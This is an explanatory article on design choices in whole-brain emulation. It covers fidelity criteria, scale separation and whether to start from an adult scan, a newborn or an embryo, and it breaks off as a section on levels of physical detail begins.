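# Design choices in whole-brain emulation: starting point, physical detail or prediction, one run or many, and the simulated environment

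## What a brain emulation is and what counts as faithful

Whole-brain emulation, known in science fiction as uploading, is the project of building a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and whether anyone has emulated an animal's depends on how strict a standard one uses. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, is the roadmap that later authors still start from. Its basic method is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and turn the scan into software that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted emulations as a test bed for neuroscience, for the economic value of copyable minds, as back-up copies of individual people, and as a practical test of some old ideas in the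 philosophy of mind.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that carry electrical signals. Roughly, a neuron adds up the input it receives from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The spike travels along a fibre to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next, mostly by releasing chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The complete map of which neurons connect to which is the connectome. It changes as connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use, and learning depends on this plasticity. A connectome is also far from a full description of a brain. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, include ion concentrations and receptor densities in the network's state, and *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study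 of fly wiring, adds that a wiring diagram shows which connections exist but not which neurons suffice for a given computation.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. A simulation, as they use the term, mimics only the outward results of a system. An emulation mimics the internal causes too, at some suitable level of description. A footnote in the roadmap gives this a mathematical form. Let the original system have a state x(t) that changes under inputs I and produces outputs O(t):

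x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

and let the model have its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, on top of that, F is the same rule as f after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes models whose outputs come out right only because someone chose G cleverly. (As printed, the tolerance applies to the states rather than the outputs, which is stricter than the sentence introducing it. The intent seems clear enough.)

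No brain model could meet the strict version for long, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A run would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

What counts as a brain emulation depends on which level of description is "suitable." Someone who emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the way its processor changes them, but can ignore the voltages inside the chips because people designed the machine so that only the bits matter. Nobody yet knows which properties of a brain correspond to the bits and which to the voltages.

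*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The report explains that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

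People in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, says in an article published by the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from the same year, Schons says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Linssen and Koene describe a whole-brain emulation as a kind of mechanistic simulation. The verb "to simulate" adds to the confusion because it often just means to compute a model forward in time, which is also how an emulation is run.

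Neither definition requires the builder to understand how a brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a database of all the necessary low-level facts, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough. If some rhythm across the cortex matters for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce it whether or not anyone knows what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders still need some understanding of function to decide which data to collect and to notice when the model is wrong.

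### The success criteria of 2008

"Behaves in essentially the same way" can mean many things, and the roadmap splits it into a ladder of success criteria.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, object by object |
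| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A good range of the basic activity that brains of the species show |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | All the behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and closer to it than any other brain's |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role and win acceptance in it |
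| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data, which Sandberg and Bostrom do not count as emulation. Emulation begins at level 3. A model built from a scan of a mouse's brain would meet level 3 if, when run, it produced the slow waves of deep sleep and later the activity of waking, without anyone having programmed in either pattern. It would meet this level even if it did nothing that a mouse would do.

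To reach level 4, the same model, given a body, would have to groom, forage, freeze at the smell of a fox and learn its way through a maze about as well as mice generally do. It would not have to resemble the mouse that was scanned. A human model at this level could learn a language or a trade without having any particular person's memories.

Level 5 is the first level at which the emulation has to match a particular individual. For animals, the roadmap's test is whether someone who knew the animal would recognize it, so an emulated dog that hides from the vacuum cleaner and waits at the door at six, as the real one did, would be a good candidate. The emulation should also keep most of the original's memories and skills. The main requirement, however, is that the emulation resemble its original more than any other brain does. This is weaker than it sounds, because people differ so much that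 a rather damaged copy could still be closer to its original than a stranger is.

An emulated accountant who does everything the job involves, and whose clients stay, meets level 6a. Sandberg and Bostrom's most demanding version of this level is a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original cannot tell whether the original or the emulation is answering them. Both versions test only outward performance, so a sufficiently good model similar to the diary model might pass them without emulating anything. This is one reason not to treat 6a as simply harder than level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom include 6b and 6c for completeness, call them hard to operationalise, and leave open whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them.

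### Scale separation

Any emulation short of an atom-by-atom copy omits some detail, and it can work only if the omissions do not affect the behaviour one wants to reproduce. Scale separation makes this possible. It holds when large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of smaller-scale events, so it can be predicted without tracking them.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's example of a laser, enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. This produces a limited number of patterns of light, called modes, which grow and decay in a regular way. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without tracking the atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this with turbulence, where swirls of every size affect one another and no gap separates the large scales to simulate from the small ones to leave out. They write that large-scale prediction then becomes impossible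 without simulating the entire microscale. This slightly overstates the problem, because engineers can estimate the average drag on a wing in turbulent air by approximating the small eddies, although they can't predict where a given eddy will be some time later. The difference also matters for brains, since estimating the odds of a person's various reactions may require less detail than reproducing that particular person.

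Nobody knows whether the brain has a level below which an emulation can ignore the details. The roadmap cites a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. This is a problem for models that lump neurons into groups, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model can ignore what happens inside a neuron or synapse. The roadmap suggests several possible levels. A model might replace a synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for its strength, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. The roadmap considers it less likely that modelling whole groups of neurons would be enough. Each option would require different amounts of data and computing power.

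If there were no scale below which detail could be ignored, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible, according to the roadmap. A model at any chosen scale would miss causes at smaller scales, and could at best be a simulation in the narrow sense. The roadmap also assumes, among other things, that brain activity is computable and that most of the body can be left out, but scale separation determines whether any level of description is worth scanning for. Scale separation remains an assumption, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved.

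### The minimal brain emulation

The 2008 ladder mostly concerns what an emulation does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) adds a standard for what goes into one, the "minimal brain emulation", which has five requirements. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, represent each neuron at least as a point (a single unit with no internal geometry), and run on a timescale fine enough to capture spikes.

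Plasticity is not on that list, so a model that cannot learn anything could qualify as a minimal emulation, though it would never reach level 4 of the older ladder. In the essay he wrote alone, Schons argues that any viable emulation must also include plasticity, some non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. He adds that no existing model has all of the components he lists. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reserves "biologically faithful" for models that also divide each neuron into several compartments and sit in a virtual body. So even within one group's work, there are at least three standards for what counts as an emulation.

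"Whole brain" needs a definition as well. In the edition of September 2025 a model counts as whole if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the biological brain. The web edition raises this to 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. For a human, the older rule would tolerate 8.6 billion missing neurons, and it would not matter which ones. The choice of threshold has consequences already. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly brain in 2024 that had, by the count in Schons's guide, a little over 127,000 neurons. Out of about 140,000 that is roughly 91 percent, which makes it a whole brain under the old rule and not under the new one. (In his essay Schons credits the model with all 140,000.)

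An emulation can meet the minimum requirements without being faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well a model's predictions match a biological reference. The fly model has most of the minimum ingredients, but its faithfulness has been established for only a couple of behaviours. When researchers fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons and let activity spread through the connectome, the resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced feeding and grooming responses. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model does not fly, court or learn.

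Matching the human brain's neuron count does not make a model an emulation either. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the authors, because MRI cannot resolve single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The model therefore fails the connectome requirement, and under the report's definition it is not a minimal emulation of the scanned author or anyone else.

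### How far the work has come

Of the five species that the 2025 report follows, the fruit fly has the most complete wiring map for a sizeable brain. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists had connected it to the video game *Doom* within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By November *ApproxBrain* described the adult fly's connectomes as effectively complete. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring about ten times. Worm models with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours, but the best recordings cover only half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes. Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons, and recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain. One collaboration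 has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish and is tracing the wiring of that same fish. The mouse has 70 million neurons, and researchers have modelled only regions of its brain, such as the column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex that the Allen Institute mentions. In humans the largest volume reconstructed at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain.

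The Allen Institute's article reports an estimate of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away. These figures are too uncertain to rely on. Schons says that the three-to-eight-year estimate comes from conversations with experts and guesses based on trends, and that his date for the human brain, the late 2040s, could slip by twenty to fifty years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

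### Three purposes

Even with enough data, someone building a brain emulation would face design choices that data can't settle. They could start from the brain of an adult, a newborn or an embryo, compute the brain's physical mechanism or predict its behaviour statistically, and follow one course of events or many. The emulation also needs some kind of body and surroundings. The right options depend on the emulation's purpose, and people who discuss the subject often fail to distinguish purposes that require quite different designs.

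The first purpose is to continue a particular person. This needs at least level 5, and the person will also care about 6b and 6c, which nobody knows how to test. The emulation has to start from that person's adult brain, because the memories exist nowhere else. A statistical imitation would fail this purpose if it had no experiences, even if it satisfied the family. A single run would be enough, and running several would raise the question of which one is the person. Current methods serve this purpose worst. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to pool data from many individuals. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, argues that measurement limits the copying of a living individual more than computing power does. Electron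 microscopy is generally done on fixed, dead tissue, and the scanners that work on living people have much lower resolution.

Producing a capable human-like mind is in some ways easier than copying a particular person. The mind has to reach level 4, and level 6a for the work it will do, but it need not match any individual. Its makers could start from an infant's brain or an embryo if they were prepared to supply a childhood, and they could average over many donors. It would still need plasticity, since a mind that cannot learn is of little use for most jobs. However, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulation could scale up "trusted human cognition" during a critical period. People usually place that kind of trust in somebody whose character they already know, which is a reason to copy an individual after all.

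An emulation can also be used to forecast what someone would do, such as how a patient would respond to a treatment or whether a negotiator would accept an offer. This use requires neither the person's survival nor general competence. The forecast is a set of outcomes with probabilities, so a single run, however exact, gives only one sample. The simulated surroundings matter a good deal, because the forecast has to be of the person's reaction to the right situation. Simulating the biological mechanism is optional, because a predictor fitted to recordings serves the forecaster just as well if it gets the probabilities right. Some current projects already lean towards fitting models to recorded data. Researchers at Stanford plan to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin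 of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. As the diary illustrates, however, a statistical predictor is least reliable in situations unlike those in its records, and those are often the situations for which somebody wants a forecast.

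## Whether to start from an adult, a newborn or an embryo

A brain at any age is the result of everything that has happened to it so far. A scan of an adult's brain captures the result of several decades, while a scan of a newborn's captures about nine months of growth. A builder who starts with an embryo has to compute nearly all of that growth. Starting later therefore requires more measurement but less computation. The choice also determines whether the emulation can be a particular person.

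### Scanning an adult

A scan is the only known way to capture an adult's memories and skills, and the method Sandberg and Bostrom focus on would destroy the brain. Technicians would freeze or chemically preserve it, cut it into thin sections and image each one. Software would then trace the neurons from section to section. Most participants at the 2007 workshop thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. A 1.4-litre brain contains about 10^21 blocks of that size, so at one byte per block the images would take up about a zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes.

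Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At the zebrafish price, tracing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. Proofreading, in which people correct the tracing software's mistakes, remains a bottleneck.

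Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells and synapses in great detail, but very little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit across the synapse, or how ion channels are distributed over the cell's membrane. These determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that some of this could be inferred from shape. For instance, a synapse from a smooth neuron of a certain form is probably inhibitory, meaning that it makes the next cell less likely to fire. They did not know how much could be inferred this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as unsolved. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and keeps the labels that mark particular molecules.

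The missing chemistry matters most when the goal is to copy a particular person. If the builders got every connection right but filled in the strengths with averages for each type of neuron, the result would be a species generic emulation, which might sleep, wake and walk as people do but lack whatever the original person had learned by strengthening some synapses more than others.

A scan that stops at the neck also loses skills, because spinal neurons learn and the circuits for standing and stepping are flexible. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulated brain attached to a generic spinal cord might need subjective months to learn to move again, much like a patient in rehabilitation. Scanning the cord as well would avoid this loss and add almost no work, since the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons.

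Even a perfect record of structure omits what the brain was doing at the time. Working memory, such as a phone number someone is about to dial, may exist only as a continuing pattern of firing. The scan may also miss calcium levels, how much transmitter each synapse had left, and the modulating chemicals between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom think the emulation would probably not remember the time just before the scan. They argue that this loss need not destroy the person, because people wake from comas, and some people who nearly drowned in cold water have recovered after hypothermia temporarily stopped their brain activity.

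The near-drowning cases are much better evidence than recoveries from coma. A comatose brain is usually still active, though abnormally, so waking from a coma shows that a mind can return after a long loss of consciousness, but not that it can return after brain activity stops. Even a nearly drowned brain, however, restarts with its receptors, ion channels and unfinished chemical reactions in place, whereas an emulation restarts from whatever the scan recorded. So these cases support the conclusion that a person can survive the loss of ongoing activity if the rest of the brain survives, but they don't show whether the scan captures enough of the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs the activity itself, and add that such a need would rule out most of the proposed scanning methods.

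### Scanning a newborn

A newborn's brain would need the same kind of scan as an adult's, with the same gaps, and a destructive scan would require an infant who has died. The scan would contain few memories of events but a great deal of structure. Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) collects examples of what animals can do with little or no experience. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice of one species dig the burrows typical of that species even when raised by foster mothers of another. Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, start working when rat pups first explore outside the nest. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them.

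In Zador's account, the genome provides a scaffolding, and experience adds knowledge of particular places, faces and words. A scan of a newborn's brain includes the scaffolding, but the emulation has to simulate years of growth and learning to produce a competent adult.

In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) studied growth after birth in the worm *C. elegans* by reconstructing the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000. Many of the new synapses strengthened existing connections, and others joined previously unconnected cells, increasing the number of connected pairs 2.4-fold. Neurons with many connections at hatching gained a disproportionate share of the new inputs. Each neuron's outputs strengthened by roughly similar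 amounts, while its inputs diverged in strength.

The layout of the brain, however, hardly changed. Cells that touched at hatching still touched in the adult, most new synapses appeared at those contacts, and larger contacts were more likely to gain one. This is encouraging for emulating a worm from hatching, because the first scan would already show most of the places where a synapse could later form. A growth model would only have to predict which of them the worm uses.

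A human infant would be harder to emulate. Witvliet and colleagues saw no systematic removal of synapses in the worm, but they call such pruning a hallmark of early development in mammals. A model of human infancy would therefore need a rule for which synapses to remove, as well as a way to add them. If the rule removed slightly too many each month, the error would build up for years before anyone noticed, and a model that seemed normal as a baby might be impaired by age ten. The result would also be harder to check, because relatives could compare an emulated adult with the person they knew, but no one can say what adult a particular infant should have become.

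Computing time is also a problem. At the pace of the Fudan University model, 1/120 of natural speed, an eighteen-year childhood would take 2,160 years. Faster hardware may solve this, but the builders would need to simulate more than one childhood, because they would have to see how a child turns out to know whether a rule of growth is right. Each child would also need a body and somebody to bring it up, and creating these children raises ethical problems that emulating an adult volunteer does not.

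### Growing a brain from an embryo

A developmental emulation begins before birth and computes the growth of the brain instead of loading a scan of a whole one. It needs a genome, a model of the early embryo that can read it, and rules for how cells behave, which researchers would have to work out from animals, cultured cells and small samples of tissue. If it worked, it would supply details that electron microscopy misses, such as the receptors and strength of each synapse, because the model would have computed them as the brain grew, at whatever level of detail it used.

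Such a model has to simulate several overlapping processes in the embryo. Cells divide, and their descendants specialize. Young neurons migrate to their final positions. Each one then sends out an axon, the fibre that will carry its spikes. The growing tip of the axon, called a growth cone, steers by sensing molecules around it, some of which attract it while others repel it. A single chemical gradient can guide many axons at once.

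*Beyond Molecular Codes* (Hassan and Hiesinger, 2015) argues that the brain's wiring comes mostly from simple rules, many of which make use of chance. It rejects the idea that molecules work like addresses, with each axon growing towards its own, because explaining how thousands of addresses come to be in the right places would be as hard as explaining the wiring. In Notch signalling, two sister cells influence each other until one becomes type A and the other type B, but which cell becomes which is unpredictable. In flies, chance determines which of thousands of variants of a surface protein, Dscam1, each neuron carries. The neuron can recognize its own variant, so its branches avoid one another and spread out.

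Neurons form synapses surprisingly unselectively. A neuron that ends up in the wrong place generally connects to whatever is there, and one with no other option will form synapses with itself. Specific wiring therefore depends largely on growth bringing the right cells together, and sometimes on activity pruning the connections they form. Hassan and Hiesinger mention a child, described by physicians in 2009, who was born without a right hemisphere. The child's left hemisphere had developed to represent both halves of the visual field, and the child's vision was close to normal. An embryo model that gave each axon a fixed destination would not reproduce this wiring.

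Growth also depends on neurons firing before they have anything to respond to. In ferrets, Shatz and colleagues saw waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before its cells could receive any outside input. The waves are random, but they help to form the orderly layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. A developmental emulation therefore has to compute growth and electrical activity together, rather than growing the tissue first and adding the activity afterward.

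Existing models cover parts of development, but none of those described here goes from a fertilized egg to a behaving animal. Hassan and Hiesinger describe a simulation in which about 5,000 growth cones in the fly's visual system follow three rules to find their partners at the same time. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro*, a study of neuronal networks grown in the laboratory, also surveys other researchers' growth models of whole nervous systems. One of these models builds the worm's network by adding neurons at their known birth times and penalizing long connections more heavily as the body lengthens. Others model human development using brain scans that cannot resolve single cells.

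Unlike a scan, an embryo model can fail to produce a brain at all. Smaller mistakes carry over into later stages of development. For example, cells that settle in the wrong layer send their axons from the wrong place, and the activity that should refine the wiring then refines a different network.

### Why a small genome does not make the task small

Part of the appeal of starting from an embryo is how little one has to put in. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits:

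3.1 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

Compare this with a bare list of the connections in an adult brain. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10^9), or about 36 bits, and there are something like 10^14 synapses:

10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits ≈ 0.45 petabytes

The list is nearly 600,000 times as large as the genome, even without the strengths of the synapses. A more efficient encoding could, for example, leave out the order of each neuron's targets, which doesn't matter. That would reduce the list to about 28 bits per synapse, but it would still be far larger than the genome.

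Zador, who did the same calculation with slightly rounder numbers, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts it at six orders of magnitude or more, though his own figures give a little under six. He concludes that the human genome cannot list the brain's connections and must contain rules for making them. Such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, although a brain wired that way would be of little use.

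Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can produce an artificial neural network that is good at something. They gave each unit of a network a label of ones and zeros, a rough stand-in for the molecules on a neuron's surface. A second, much smaller network represented the genome. It took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network to recognize handwritten digits, trained the small one to approximate the resulting strengths, and used the approximation as the large network's next starting point. They repeated this many times.

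A small network with about 2,000 parameters could generate a large one with about 600,000. The large network recognized 94 percent of new digits before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for an ordinary, fully trained network. With a still smaller "genome", less than a thousandth the size of the large network, accuracy was 79 percent. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths, performance fell to chance, so the small network had captured more than their overall distribution. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports comparable success on two other tasks with recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back on itself.

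This is decent evidence that a short description can be enough for innate skill, but not much evidence about how hard growth is to compute. A thousandfold compression is far less than 600,000-fold, and the "genome" for digits did not help when the task changed to recognizing clothes. The experiments also differ in kind from growth, because one can compute the connection between any two units directly, without working out any of the others. Shuvaev and colleagues say that they did not intend a realistic model of development.

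Real development seems to have no such look-up. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger argues that the information in a brain has to unfold step by step, which takes time and energy, and that there are no shortcuts. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes his reasoning that active genes make products that change which genes become active next. A given step may be possible only in a state that the embryo passes through once. Finding out where the process ends requires going through it in order.

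The book compares brain growth to cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. Some of these, such as Rule 110, can carry out any computation, and no general formula gives their distant future faster than running them. Simple rules can therefore make it necessary to compute every step, but this doesn't show that brain growth is like that throughout. Different accidents during growth still lead to broadly the same kind of brain, which suggests that a model could ignore some of the detail. The three rules for the fly's visual system do this by replacing a great many molecular encounters, but somebody still has to run them from start to finish. The most plausible reading of Hiesinger's argument is that a builder may be able to simplify the steps but can't skip to the end.

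Hiesinger also says that a gigabyte of genome can produce much more than a gigabyte of information. This is true if information is measured by the space needed to store the connectome. In a stricter sense, information is the length of the shortest description of the result, and a process with no chance and no outside input adds nothing to it, because the result can be described by giving the program and an instruction to run it. Anything in a brain that doesn't follow from its starting state and the laws of chemistry comes from accidents of growth and from experience. The genome contains neither, so the builder of an embryo model has to supply both.

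A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, so the builder also has to supply a simulated cell. The genome's 0.8 gigabytes don't describe how proteins fold, stick together and diffuse. In a real embryo these processes happen through physics, but an emulator has to compute them or find an adequate substitute.

In an adult brain, by contrast, the computation involved in development has already happened, and a scan copies the result. Hiesinger's "no shortcuts" argument is therefore a strong objection to building a particular kind of brain from a genome with little computation, but not to copying an adult brain.

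### What a newborn brings from the womb

The choice between a newborn and an embryo depends partly on how the months before birth affect the brain. Late in pregnancy a fetus can hear, and flavours from the mother's food can reach it, so a newborn may already be used to certain sounds and tastes. The mother's hormones and diet will also have influenced how the brain grew. A scan at birth captures these effects to the extent that they are visible in the tissue, even if the builder does not know what caused them.

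Someone who starts from an embryo has to model a womb, with sounds muffled by the mother's body and a chemical supply that changes from week to week. For adults, Sandberg and Bostrom think a model of body chemistry would be complicated but simple compared with a model of the brain. The brain depends on nutrients, hormones, salinity, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals, but the body has only about 2,000 to 2,500 relevant compounds, and their levels mostly change no faster than about once a second.

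A wrong hormone level could do more lasting harm to an emulated embryo than to an emulated adult. In an adult, the operators may see a change in mood or appetite and correct the level. During growth, the same error could affect how many neurons form or where their axons go, and restoring the right level afterwards would not rewire the brain. The builders would therefore have to know in advance what the hormone levels should be at each stage of development.

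Builders who start from an embryo would also have to know which abilities come from the rules of growth and which from experience in the womb. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like objects before birth among the abilities that seem hard-coded in humans. If that is correct, a good enough embryo model would acquire this ability without being shown any faces. But familiarity with the mother's voice can't come from a genome, so the model would have to hear her. Builders who start from a newborn scan don't have to sort abilities into these two groups.

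How much the omissions would matter depends on what the emulation is for. A capable mind could presumably do without a memory of muffled speech, and carers could make up for its absence soon after birth. Errors in the chemistry seem much more dangerous, because they could damage the emulation's ability to learn from anyone.

### The same genome does not give the same brain

An emulation grown from a particular person's genome would have none of that person's memories. Experiments on genetically identical animals suggest that it may not have the same temperament and talents, or a closely matching brain, either.

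The worm ought to be the most favourable case. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that its genome could hold about 200 million bits, while a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which would take only about 90,000. Zador used the worm as an example of wiring so stereotyped that the genome could encode it as a table.

Although the worm's genome has room for a complete list of connections, the eight brains that Witvliet and colleagues reconstructed suggest that it doesn't contain one. About 43 percent of the connections between cells varied from one worm to another. These were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they made up only 16 percent of all synapses. Variation was smallest in the connections that motor neurons make and largest in those of modulatory neurons, which release chemicals diffusely and may not need precise targets.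 The percentages are rough because the sample included only two adults, and some of the differences may reflect what the individual worms had experienced.

Differences in wiring matter for this question only if they change what the animal does, and in one fruit fly circuit they do. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) examines a group of visual neurons whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain, more in some flies than in others. In the experiment, flies walked back and forth between two dark stripes that they could see but not reach. Some kept to a narrow path and others wandered, and each fly's habit stayed much the same from day to day. The flies with more asymmetric wiring headed more directly towards the stripes.

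To test whether a third factor explained the correlation, the team silenced the neurons, and the relation between wiring and behaviour disappeared. When they made the wiring more asymmetric, flies oriented better. The trait was not heritable. Chance during growth had permanently made some flies walk straight and others wander.

How far this applies to people is uncertain. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different* notes that humans use the same cellular mechanisms as flies and that human brains also differ in structure. It suggests that chance might explain some of the differences between identical twins who grow up together. Such twins are weaker evidence than the flies because they have different experiences even in the same household, but they are a good guide to the best result that starting from a genome could achieve. Growing an emulation from a living woman's genome would produce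 something like her identical twin, decades younger and with a different childhood. Using a genome assembled from both her parents' genes would produce someone who could have been her sibling.

Running the simulated growth again with different random numbers would produce a different twin, and many runs would show the range of people that one genome allows. Even if one of them matched the original, the builder could recognize the match only by knowing how the original's brain is wired, which would require the scan that the method was supposed to avoid.

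None of this is a defect for someone who only wants a capable human-like mind, since one healthy twin is as useful as another.

### The scanless proposal

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a forum post, argues for starting from an embryo anyway. Its writer calls the idea very speculative, claims no expertise, and is mainly interested in simulated humans as a safer basis for superintelligence. Researchers would use chemistry simulations to build models of proteins, then use those to build models of organelles, the working parts inside a cell, and finally models of whole cells. At each level, they would adjust the simulation until it matched laboratory data, then train a model to reproduce its behaviour with less computation. If the cell models were accurate enough and took little enough computation, researchers could use them to grow a simulated brain.

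One of the better arguments for starting from an embryo is that the simulation would consist of millions of copies of the same kind of part. The copies share the same parameters, so fitting them takes far less data than fitting every part separately. A scan, by contrast, has to measure each synapse. The advantage is real but smaller than it first appears, because two neurons with the same genome can behave quite differently depending on what has happened to them since they formed. The accuracy of a cell model therefore depends on the history it is given.

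The central claim is that simulating all of brain development "might not be that much harder" than simulating part of it. A useful emulation has to learn, and the plasticity that an adult needs for learning is a continuation of brain development, so any emulation that learns must simulate part of development anyway.

Sandberg and Bostrom report that synaptic spines in the adult brain (the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit) can change within hours or days, though most remain stable for months. Over months, the branches of neurons also grow, retract and sprout new tips. Sandberg and Bostrom think this remodelling probably matters for learning, and they say that simulating it would require models of the geometry and mechanics of cells. To that extent the post is right, because an emulation that adjusts only the strengths of a fixed set of synapses leaves out something that real brains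 do.

But this list leaves out most of what makes an embryo hard to compute. New neurons form in a few regions of the adult brain, but hardly at all in the neocortex, the large folded outer part. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could leave out new neurons. An adult brain also doesn't have to turn one cell into billions of specialized ones, move them into layers, or guide axons across the whole brain to their targets. An adult emulation needs rules for local changes in an existing network, and a developmental emulation also needs the rules that form that network.

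An embryo model also tolerates less error than an adult emulation. In an adult emulation, a slightly wrong rule for adding spines gradually degrades a brain that worked at the start. An embryo model doesn't start with a working brain, and each stage takes its starting conditions from the one before, so errors carry forward. The argument is a much more convincing case for scanning a newborn, whose neurons are largely in place, than for starting with an embryo.

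The post recommends trying roundworms first and checking the simulated embryo against real ones before going further. This seems the right place to begin because the adult worm's wiring is so well known. A growth model of the worm should produce the stable connections in every run, and the variable ones about as often as real worms have them. There is little reason to expect a growth model to succeed with the human brain's 86 billion neurons until one has done this for the worm's 302.

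## How much physical detail to simulate

An emulation can't track everything in a brain, so its builders have to choose how much physical detail to include. It might track the average activity of whole regions, every neuron's spikes, or the position of every molecule.

### Eleven levels of detail

At the 2007 workshop John Fiala proposed a scale of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted for their roadmap. (These levels describe what a model contains, whereas the success criteria describe what it achieves.)

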